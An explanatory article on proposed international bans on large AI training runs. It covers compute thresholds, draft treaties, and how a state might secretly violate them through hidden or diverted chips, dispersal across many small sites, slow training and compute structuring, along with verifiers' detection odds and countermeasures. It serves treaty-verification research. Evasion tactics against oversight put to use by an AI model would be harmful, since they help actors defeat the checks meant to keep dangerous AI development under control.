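# Secret violations of an international ban on large AI training runs, and the state adversaries that verification must assume

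## What would a ban on large training runs forbid?

A ban on large AI training runs is a proposed kind of arms-control agreement. Member states would promise not to train AI models with more than a set amount of computation, to stop anyone in their territory from doing so, and to let other states check that they comply. Supporters fear that AI much more capable than people could escape human control, or could tempt one nuclear power to strike another first. No such agreement exists, but researchers have drafted several in enough detail to examine how a member might cheat and whether the others would notice.

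### Training and its unit of measurement

A current AI model consists of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, and a training run sets them automatically. Computers feed the model an example, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The largest phase is usually pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a large collection of documents. Smaller phases, known as post-training or fine-tuning, then adapt the model to follow instructions, write software or reason through long problems.

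Training a model consists of arithmetic, and the size of a training run is the total number of operations it takes. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, measures the speed of a chip, not the size of a run. Engineers estimate that pretraining takes about six FLOP per weight per fragment of text. A model with 70 billion weights that learns from 2.4 trillion fragments therefore takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, a one followed by 24 zeros.

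Ordinary processors are far too slow for large training runs. Developers use AI chips, which perform thousands of operations at once, and connect them into clusters so that many chips can work on one job. The usual standard of comparison is the H100, a chip made by the American company NVIDIA. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, whatever chips supply it.

The H100's rated speed is 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so a realistic figure is about 40% of that:

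- 0.4 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip
- 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day
- 10²⁴ ÷ (3.4 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 29,000 chip-days

At 40% of peak throughput, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP occupies 1,000 H100s for about a month, or 16 H100s for five years. Chip-time grows in proportion to FLOP, so a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 290 chip-days. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 29 million chip-days, or nine to ten months on 100,000 chips. The 40% is an assumption, and a less skilled operator would achieve less.

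### Why the drafts count computation

Treaty drafters would rather restrict what models can do than how much computation is used to train them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) states this preference outright and explains why it limits computation instead. Developers can estimate the computation before they start training, but nobody can confidently predict the model's abilities at that point. Testing the model afterwards comes too late for a treaty meant to stop dangerous models from existing at all.

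Computation also needs hardware that is expensive and hard to make. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines for advanced chips (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips use. Inspectors can monitor a handful of factories, but they would have no similar sites to watch if a treaty tried to control ideas or data.

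Still, total FLOP is only a rough guide to capability, and it becomes less accurate over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. Some advances are sudden, such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which cut the computation needed 7.2-fold by itself. At the average rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after two years produce a model as capable as one that took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the outset. That is more than was used to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), which Scher and colleagues counted as near the frontier in 2025. Because a fixed limit would permit steadily better models, their draft also restricts research into better training methods, a step they call "controversial and normally a bad idea", and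 lets officials revise the limits.

### The strictest draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition, and each holds a veto over its decisions. The limits on training are these:

- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
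- Nobody may carry out a post-training run above 10²³ FLOP.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need prior approval and accept monitoring.
- Training runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. No treaty can recall those copies, so the draft treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, which limits how far anyone can build on it.

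For a run in the monitored band, the developer first gives the coalition's technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors, both on site, must then approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques from an approved list, and the technical body can halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities. The technical body can also grant exemptions, such as for medical technology or self-driving cars. Running an existing model remains legal.

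The draft's definitions close some obvious loopholes. "Training run" covers every process that adjusts a model's weights, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Developers can often train faster by using shorter, less precise numbers, so the draft counts either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

A second set of rules covers the chips. Any cluster above the registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must sit in a declared facility open to inspectors. A separate limit on memory covers some smaller clusters. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, if the links between their host machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner networks them to work on a job together. Each state has 120 days to find and register its clusters,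 with chip types, quantities and serial numbers where available, and must update the list every 90 days. It must give two weeks' notice before moving any of these chips. Broken chips stay registered until inspectors have watched their destruction. Smaller sets of chips can remain outside the system if their owners do not combine them, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for forbidden training.

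Based on the chip-day figure, sixteen H100s would need five years to reach the main ban's threshold, so a single unregistered cluster is little threat to it. The lower limits are much easier to violate secretly, because the same sixteen chips would pass the post-training ban of 10²³ FLOP in about six months and enter the monitored band at 10²² in about 18 days. Scher and colleagues put the latter at "around one week", which matches chips running at their full rated speed. The draft therefore relies heavily on owners of small clusters to obey the lower limits, or on someone to report them if they don't.

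### How far the drafts differ

Three other proposals, all published in 2025, set numerical limits: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison and adds conversions into H100s. A dash means the proposal gives no figure.

| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
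|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Same limit in H100 chip-days | 29,000 | 290,000 | 29 million | 29 million |
| Ban on post-training above | 10²³ FLOP | – | – | – |
| Licence or monitoring for training above | 10²² FLOP | – | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Ban on computing speed above | – | – | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) |
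| Licence or monitoring for clusters above | 16 H100s | – | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

The thresholds in the draft bans differ by a factor of a thousand, and so does the size of the project a violator would have to hide. Under the strictest draft, a violation can take as little as 1,000 chips running for a month, out of a world stock that Koopmanschap and Barten put at 20.2 million. Under the two loosest, it takes 100,000 chips running for close to a year. Any claim about whether a state could conceal a forbidden training run must therefore specify the threshold.

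Miotti and colleagues also limit computing speed, as does Aguirre. Scher and colleagues do so only by putting clusters under inspection. A speed limit makes large training runs take longer. At full speed, the largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues would permit needs about three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Under Aguirre's higher limit, the largest permitted cluster needs about four months.

### Three routes to a violation

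A violator needs chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory classify possible violations by where those chips come from. They start from the principle that any hardware sufficient for a violation must be under control. Such hardware can end up outside control in three ways.

A state could leave some of the chips it already owns off the register when the agreement begins, then train on them at a site the inspectors do not know about.

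**Diverted new chips.** Chips leave a factory after the agreement begins and never reach a declared facility, or a factory outside the tracking system makes them.

**Misused declared chips.** Inspectors know where the chips are, but the owner uses them for a forbidden training run under cover of permitted work.

The routes interact, because the search for hidden chips can end only if the coalition tracks every new chip. With that tracking, a hidden stock can be no larger than it was on the first day. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that the drafters had paid more attention to the misuse of declared chips than to the other two routes. By their analysis, the search for hidden chips is the first safeguard to fail as thresholds fall, because smaller violations fit in more ordinary buildings. They want research to continue on all three routes rather than concentrate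 on that search, where progress may be harder.

Nobody has to declare a small cluster, such as 16 H100s in a university basement. It becomes part of a violation only when someone joins it to many others for one large training run. A register of individual clusters does not cover this case, but Koopmanschap and Barten's principle does, because it applies to every combination of chips above the threshold.

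Their analysis assumes that each safeguard works as designed, and leaves open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other enforces the rules honestly at home. A government that suspects a company can seize its records, question its staff and search its premises, but if the government itself is the suspect, the officials who compile the register may be the ones falsifying it.

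### Where diplomacy stands

As of December 2026, no treaty limits the size of training runs, and public accounts of the autumn's diplomacy mention no negotiations towards one. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their draft was missing, and proposed building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

The talks between the United States and China have reached that first stage at most. In September the two governments agreed to what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was to meet by November. In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct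 channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A news summary of the speech, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, a week after the speech, nobody had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert.

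Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination on its security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The most concrete result was an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent's remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement restricts how AI is used but not how it is trained. The leaders plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

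The United Nations has a wider membership and a looser agenda. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to assess evidence and build agreement (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). When the Dialogue first met, in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as priorities, but not limits on training (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026). A slowdown does have some unlikely supporters, though. Stokel-Walker reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up, and that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis support the idea but haven't worked out the details.

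Meanwhile, the United States is controlling chips to keep its own lead. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of the chips it was still allowed to buy while it tried to build its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind. New chips are easy to track because few factories make them. If China succeeds, there will be more factories to track, and the new ones will be in China, one of the two states that most need to trust the count of chips.

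## Why would a ban push violators towards secrecy and dispersal?

Without a ban, AI developers have little reason to hide their chips and good reasons to keep them together. Rahman explains in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that chips in one building can exchange data over very fast links and recover more easily from breakdowns, and that one maintenance team can reach all of them. The research group Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

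Companies sometimes spread a training run over several sites, mainly because no single site can get enough electricity. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, say the largest runs use well above 100 megawatts, which is about what 80,000 households use. They name GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as models trained across several data centres. They call a run "distributed" only if it has one coordinator, and "decentralised" if volunteers supply the chips and nobody is in charge. A state's secret training run would be distributed in this sense.

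Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that a ban would reverse the preference for a few huge sites. A lawful developer wants the cheapest arrangement, but a violator must also consider the chance of being seen, and will pay more for sites that are harder to see. In their example, a training run needs 100,000 H100s. That many chips in one place would probably attract attention. The violator could instead use 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each, and if this cost an illustrative 30% more, a state that badly wanted the model could easily afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, below the 10 megawatts at which Koopmanschap and Barten think satellite detection becomes reliable.

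Scher and Thiergart also argue that companies avoid many methods because they cost a little more, and that it is a mistake to conclude from this that a state could not use them. That seems right, but it only removes a reason for thinking dispersal impossible, and doesn't show that dispersal would hide a violation. A small site is harder to find than a large one, but the violator now has 20 of them, and the discovery of any one might be enough to reveal the violation.

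### The chance of finding at least one site

A toy model makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose a violator splits K chips evenly over n sites, and that over the life of the project the verifiers find any given site with probability d. If the discoveries are independent, all n sites escape with probability (1 − d)ⁿ, so the verifiers find at least one with probability

P = 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

Here are three cases for K = 100,000, with invented values of d:

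- 20 sites of 5,000 chips, d = 0.1: P ≈ 88%
- 10,000 sites of 10 chips, d = 0.0001: P ≈ 63%
- 10,000 sites of 10 chips, d = 0.00001: P ≈ 10%

When d is small, P depends almost entirely on n × d, the number of sites the verifiers can expect to find. Dispersal therefore helps the violator only if d falls faster than n rises. Going from 20 sites to 10,000 multiplies n by 500. If d also fell 500-fold, to 0.0002, the chance of exposure would be 86%, almost the same as with 20 sites.

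The little evidence available suggests that d falls steeply at first as sites get smaller. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s needs a conspicuous cooling plant, one with 1,000 needs chillers like those of a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Violators probably gain less from going smaller still, because a container already looks ordinary from outside and every additional site needs a power supply, an internet connection and someone to repair the machines.

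Parshall (2026) works out a version of this model for the United States in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. The violator hides each group of chips on the premises of a business that uses at least five times as much electricity, so that the extra load doesn't stand out. About 235,000 American sites could conceal a group of 16 chips, but fewer than 1,000 could conceal a group of 2,048. The table gives the number of sites a two-year training run would need, and the number of random inspections a year needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

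| Size of training run | Sites of 16 chips | Sites of 128 chips | Sites of 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 sites, 24,112 inspections | 2 sites, 8,239 inspections | 1 site, 329 inspections |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 sites, 2,649 inspections | 18 sites, 1,627 inspections | 1 site, 329 inspections |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 sites, 267 inspections | 174 sites, 181 inspections | 12 sites, 77 inspections |

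Dispersal is a much bigger problem for a treaty with a low threshold than for one with a high threshold. Spreading the largest run over 1,313 sites instead of 12 makes the inspectors' job only three and a half times as big, while spreading the smallest over 13 sites instead of one makes it 73 times as big. The limit in the strictest draft treaty is lower still, at 10²⁴ FLOP, and Rahman estimates that a two-year run of that size would fit on two 16-chip sites. By the same arithmetic, inspectors would need about 90,000 visits a year to catch it, roughly three times the number of inspections the American workplace-safety agency carries out each year.

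These numbers rest on assumptions that favor the inspectors. They assume that every visit to a guilty site uncovers the chips, and that small groups don't hide inside much larger businesses. If small groups can hide this way, Parshall's figures for the three sizes of run rise to about 40,000, 6,700 and 800 inspections a year. Most importantly, Parshall assumes a private violator in a country whose electricity data the inspectors can trust. A government that controls the grid could falsify the data, and the inspectors could no longer be sure that the list of 235,000 candidates was complete.

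The toy model also assumes that discovering one site ends the whole project. Rahman thinks that evidence from a single site can expose the rest. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, published by MIRI, where Scher and Rahman work, goes further and calls it "highly unlikely" that a violator could keep such a project secret. But Rahman concedes that the verifiers might be unable to prove that a site belongs to a larger training run, and that newer training methods keep working when some sites drop out. If the verifiers needed to find three sites before other governments believed them, then with 20 sites and d = 0.1, their chance of finding at least three would be only 32%.

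The assumption that sites are detected independently is also doubtful. A government would probably protect all its sites in the same way, so they would tend to escape detection or be found together. For any given d, this lowers the chance that the verifiers find at least one. In the 20-site case, that chance would be 10% instead of 88% if the sites were perfectly linked. But some people would know about many sites, and a single defector could reveal them all, however well each was hidden. It is unclear how many such people there would be. Rahman expects hundreds of sites to require a substantial workforce. Parshall calculates that one or two full-time technicians could keep 130 small sites running, but treats this as a bare minimum, since electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something odd.

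Whether any of these risks would deter a violator depends on the stakes. Parshall uses a standard result from the theory of inspections, which holds that cheating is rational only if the chance of getting caught is below gain ÷ (gain + penalty). At an 88% chance of exposure, the forbidden model would have to be worth more than seven times the penalty. That threshold falls to 1.7 times the penalty at 63% and about a ninth of it at 10%. A government that expected the model to decide a war might accept a much higher chance of exposure than a company would.

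### Why a secret training run could take two years

A violator can also hide by training slowly, because the same total FLOP takes fewer chips if they run for longer. In today's industry, however, a very long training run is a waste, because a rival who starts later with better equipment will finish first. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* (2022) expressed this as a formula.

Suppose the useful computation per day available to a new project grows at a steady rate g, and that a project keeps the chips, methods and budget it started with. A training run that starts at time t and must finish at time D then achieves a total proportional to e^(gt) × (D − t). Starting later raises the first factor and lowers the second. The product is largest when D − t = 1/g, so the longest run worth doing is

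T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

Here g_H is the growth rate of hardware performance per dollar, g_S that of software efficiency, and g_I that of spending, each expressed as the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. In Epoch AI's original figures, expected hardware improvements alone limited a run to about three and a half years, and adding growing budgets cut that limit to nine months.

Rahman applies the formula to the world as it is and to a world under the strictest draft treaty:

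- **Current growth.** Hardware improves 1.37-fold a year, software threefold and spending 3.5-fold. T = 1 / (0.315 + 1.099 + 1.253) ≈ 0.375 years, or about 4.5 months.
- **Growth under the treaty.** Hardware improves by 6% a year, software by 50% and spending by 3%. T = 1 / (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) ≈ 2.03 years, or about 740 days.

The difference is large in terms of what a violator has to hide. To finish in 4.5 months, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs around 210,000 H100s. In 740 days, 40,000 are enough. (Parshall's table implies about half as many, because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast on these chips.)

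The growth rates under the treaty are guesses that Rahman made after corresponding with the drafters. The draft is meant to stop hardware and software progress altogether, and Rahman assumes that it partly succeeds. Software progress affects T the most. If the restrictions on research failed and methods kept improving threefold a year, while hardware and spending slowed as planned, T would be about ten months.

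Rahman accepts that a slow secret project gives verifiers longer to find it, but points out that a fast project needs more sites. In the simplest case, the two effects cancel exactly. Suppose the verifiers have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding each site in each month. A violator could use 120 sites for 4 months or 20 sites for 24 months. Either way, the project takes 480 site-months and has a 38% chance of exposure.

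Some risks don't follow that rule. The violator recruits people to buy and install the equipment only once per site, so if that is when detection is most likely, it is safer to run a few sites for a long time. But a leak from the central team, or a new government that wants to confess, becomes more likely every month, however many sites there are. Rahman expects at least some violators to choose a long training run, including those seeking the most capable models. But even with six months instead of two years, the networks that Rahman modelled exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins.

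### The precedent in banking

People already split large activities into small ones to stay under legal thresholds. American banks must report large cash transactions to the government, and some customers break up their deposits to avoid the report. Investigators call this structuring, and AI researchers have borrowed the word. Kryś and colleagues use "compute structuring" for dividing a training run into smaller jobs that run in parallel with different cloud companies. Seferis and Fist's *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* defines it more broadly, as any splitting or modification of computing work to avoid regulation. Seferis and Fist think cloud companies could probably detect it. Kryś and colleagues are more cautious, because the companies would have to share information to do so. They also don't know how likely anyone is to try it.

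Rahman finds the banking precedent encouraging because investigators do catch people who structure their deposits, but they can do so only because banks keep records and hand them over. The illegal cannabis farms of British Columbia are a similar case. At their peak, by Parshall's estimate, some 4,000 of them were stealing electricity, each using about as much as a 16-chip site. The power company cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the electricity it sent down its lines with what its meters recorded. In both cases, an organisation with good records wanted to find the culprits. If a government owns the chips and the buildings and controls the power company, nobody is in that position. Both precedents are decent evidence that a threshold will lead people to split up their activities, but much weaker evidence on whether a state that did so would be caught.

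### When a violator would prefer something else

Scher and Thiergart don't claim that every violator would disperse. A state with suitable terrain might prefer one large, well-hidden site. In the toy model, a single site that the verifiers have a 50% chance of finding is safer than 20 sites with a 10% chance each. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an undersea site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions, mainly because large training runs need so much hands-on repair. Underground sites are far easier to maintain and easier to build in secret, although they may be easier to detect once built. A single hidden site makes most sense for a state that can build in secret and trusts a small group of people more than a large one. It would also avoid most of the efficiency losses of training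 over long distances.

A state may not need to build anything new if it already has places that inspectors cannot enter. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that governments may hold large numbers of AI chips in military data centres and refuse to let anyone track them, and that some may stockpile chips before a treaty starts. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be too easy to hide AI chips among other computers, and advise governments not to put AI data centres in sensitive military facilities. A violator has little reason to run hundreds of small sites if the treaty exempts such places, if inspectors' access to them is weak, or if monitoring of declared chips cannot distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work. Dispersal becomes attractive when inspectors can enter large data centres and work out what the chips there are being used for.

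A state could also train openly. It could announce that it was leaving the treaty, or throw the inspectors out, and use its existing data centres at full efficiency. With 100,000 H100s, it would pass the strictest draft's limit in about seven hours and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. Scher and Thiergart leave withdrawal and enforcement out of their analysis, which leaves a gap in the incentive argument, because they explain how a violator would hide but not why it would want to. It would want to hide if it feared the response, or if it needed its rivals to keep obeying the treaty while it caught up. If it expected only a slow or weak response and didn't mind a race, open withdrawal would be better. Barnett worries that leaders may not be willing to threaten force in extreme cases, but also suspects that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI programmes would be frightened enough to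 act against a violator.

Stealing a model takes fewer resources than any of these, if there is one worth stealing. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but can then run on a single cluster of only a few chips. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A state with good spies and few chips would therefore do better to steal a model than to train one, if another country had a badly guarded model that was better than any the state could train in secret. But if the ban is working, nobody has trained a forbidden model recently, so the best model left to steal predates the treaty.

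Finally, a violator could work on better algorithms instead of acquiring more chips. The strictest draft cites a threefold yearly saving in computation, which is at the bottom of the range Barnett collects; the top is 60-fold. At the threefold rate, a model that now needs 10²⁷ FLOP to train would need only 10²⁴ in a little over six years. At the 60-fold rate, this would take about 20 months. If a treaty managed to hold software progress to 50% a year, it would take 17 years. This route suits a state with strong researchers and few spare chips, although Barnett notes that relatively few people can advance the frontier, and other governments might notice if some of them disappeared into a secret programme.

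Better algorithms would also make dispersal easier. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 131 of Parshall's 16-chip sites today would need about 44 next year and 15 the year after. To catch a network of 15 sites, Parshall's inspectors would have to make more than 21,000 visits a year.

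## What is a well-resourced state assumed to be able to do?

Researchers who design verification for AI treaties usually plan for violations by a state, because a government can falsify the records that would expose a company. Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China would check on each other, and assume that either might spend billions of dollars on AI and possibly billions more on defeating the verification. They also assume that the violator has physical access to the chips and is as skilled as any attacker in the world.

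### The highest level of attacker

Scher and Thiergart take their scale for the violator's skill from the American think tank RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attempts to steal AI models into five levels of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale to study the theft of training methods. The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

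| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | 10 | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, and insiders acting alone |
| OC4 | 100 | One year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

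Under the full definition of OC5, the 1,000 people have expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, in fields that include hacking, recruiting spies and physical break-ins. They use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades. The state also gives them legal cover and can intercept communications for them.

The largest states have far more capacity than one such operation needs. RAND cites a remark by the director of the FBI implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. It also cites an American military budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. Because states maintain and reuse their tools, each new attack costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer. Even so, OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most, whereas the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.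 A violator that spent several billion dollars on defeating verification would be paying for several OC5 operations at once.

RAND's scale fits a treaty violator imperfectly, because RAND mostly had in mind a foreign state trying to steal a model from a company that was trying to stop it. A treaty violator would tamper with equipment in its own country, where it controls the building and can question anyone who gets suspicious. RAND warns that companies are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against targets at home, so the comparison with OC5 may understate the problem in this respect.

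The evidence about what these attackers can do is also thin. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. Many of those with a national-security background said most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concludes that its estimates could well be too low, but secrecy also makes it hard to show that they are too high.

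### Why the cost has to rise a hundredfold

A safeguard that makes cheating slightly more expensive is nearly useless against such an adversary. The 30% extra cost in the example of 20 dispersed sites may well deter a company, which has to recover its costs from customers, but not a state. Scher and Thiergart therefore want verification and enforcement to make violations several orders of magnitude costlier, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long.

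How much this would achieve depends on the training threshold. At the 40% efficiency used earlier, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 80,000 H100s for a year. With a hundredfold penalty, it would take 8 million, or about two-fifths of the world's stock. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need 8,000 H100s for a year instead of 80. At the $25,000 a chip that Rahman assumes, 8,000 chips cost $200 million, which is well within the budget of one OC5 operation. A treaty with a low threshold therefore can't rely on cost alone and must also find violators or keep them from getting the chips.

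Scher and Thiergart think weaker safeguards are still worth having, because a regime can combine them. Three safeguards that each made a run five times as expensive would together make it 125 times as expensive, if the violator had to overcome all three. But a violator can often avoid some of them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that a rational violator will choose the route where it is least likely to get caught, so a regime is roughly as strong as its weakest part. For example, safeguards on declared chips, however many and however good, don't cover undeclared chips.

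### How other researchers describe the violator

Baker and colleagues also plan for states determined to hide a violation, but they aim to catch only large projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The smallest violations of the strictest draft treaty, which would use 1,000 chips for one month, could fall outside that range.

A 2026 working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, makes worst-case assumptions about nearly every party. It assumes that the violator is a government working with all its domestic companies, and that the verifier is a similar alliance that wants to use its access to steal the other side's models, code and data. The table compares the three sets of assumptions.

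| | Money and skill | Access to chips | Help from insiders | Tampering in the supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Billions of dollars, OC5 | Physical access | Whistleblowers and staff interviews would probably still work | A state may plant hidden weaknesses during manufacture |
| Baker and colleagues | Possibly "extremely capable" | Owns the chips and may control their surroundings | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices | Designers and manufacturers may be untrustworthy, but scans and disclosed designs might help |
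| *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* | The most advanced hacking skills in the world | Owns and runs the chips while the verifier monitors the building | Government and companies collude, and may try to recruit guards and inspectors | Neither side trusts the other's chips, even after inspecting them |

The difference over access is smaller than it looks. At a hidden site, the state's engineers can take chips apart unobserved, with as much time as they need. At a declared site, the system overview proposes that the verifier record who enters and which devices they touch, so a state with "physical access" to a declared chip may have only a few supervised minutes with it.

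The disagreement about supply chains has larger consequences. Baker and colleagues think that two rivals might trust a monitoring device if they agreed on its design, watched its manufacture and took random samples apart. The system overview rejects this approach for any device containing a computer chip. Each side would instead rely only on chips made in its own country, and would keep the most critical devices very simple. The two sides would not need to agree on whose chips are free of tampering, but they would have to build much of the equipment twice.

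*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is pessimistic mainly about the conditions verifiers would face. It assumes that training across many sites loses very little efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly increase what a given number of chips can do. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover too. Under these conditions, a violator needs fewer chips and has a respectable excuse for keeping inspectors out. The paper still concludes that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but say that verifiers can't yet count on the technical methods to resist circumvention.

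### What changes when the violator is a state

Rahman rates six countermeasures to distributed training, first against private violators and then against states. Rahman assumes that each measure has been successfully implemented. The last column shows the burden on everyone who obeys the rules.

| Countermeasure | Against a private violator | Against a state | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
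| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Limit on memory in unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

These ratings are one researcher's judgements and aren't based on experiments. Rahman doesn't say how effective a measure must be to count as "high". Rahman's simulations model a well-resourced AI developer, so the ratings for states go beyond what the simulations cover.

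Whistleblower programmes and bandwidth caps lose the most effectiveness when the violator is a state. Rahman explains that a programme run by one country can't easily reach people inside another country's secret project. The American securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30% of any resulting penalty, which is a strong incentive for an employee of a private firm but a much weaker one for an engineer whose government would treat the report as treason.

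Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic than Rahman about whistleblowers, even though they assume a state adversary. This may be partly because they have different staff in mind. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees meet inspectors regularly, so that a government can't easily cut them off. That could work at a declared data centre if the government agreed to it. But nobody would arrange such meetings at a site whose existence was secret, so Rahman's low rating seems about right for hidden sites.

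Rahman doesn't explain the low rating for bandwidth caps against states, but a likely reason is that a government can order its telephone companies to ignore the cap, or can lay its own cables. Rahman rates caps highly against private violators, but elsewhere in the same paper calls them "likely ineffective" because a determined developer could get round them. A fast connection costs almost nothing compared with the hardware at each site, and regulators couldn't audit every broadband customer. A cap would work only if it also slowed down ordinary households, which explains the "extreme" burden.

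A chip registry's rating drops by only one grade when the violator is a state rather than a private actor. A private violator would have to smuggle chips past the registry or manufacture its own. A state could do either more easily, but it would still need a large supply of chips that nobody had counted.

The memory limit gets the same rating against both because it makes distributed training less efficient for anyone. By Rahman's estimate, a violator would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost about 50% more. The "medium" rating seems too high against a state. A 50% increase is far below the hundredfold target, and a state that is already breaking the training ban may be just as willing to break the rule on registering clusters. The limit helps mainly if the state has to keep its sites small to avoid discovery, because it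 then needs more sites and verifiers have more chances to find one.

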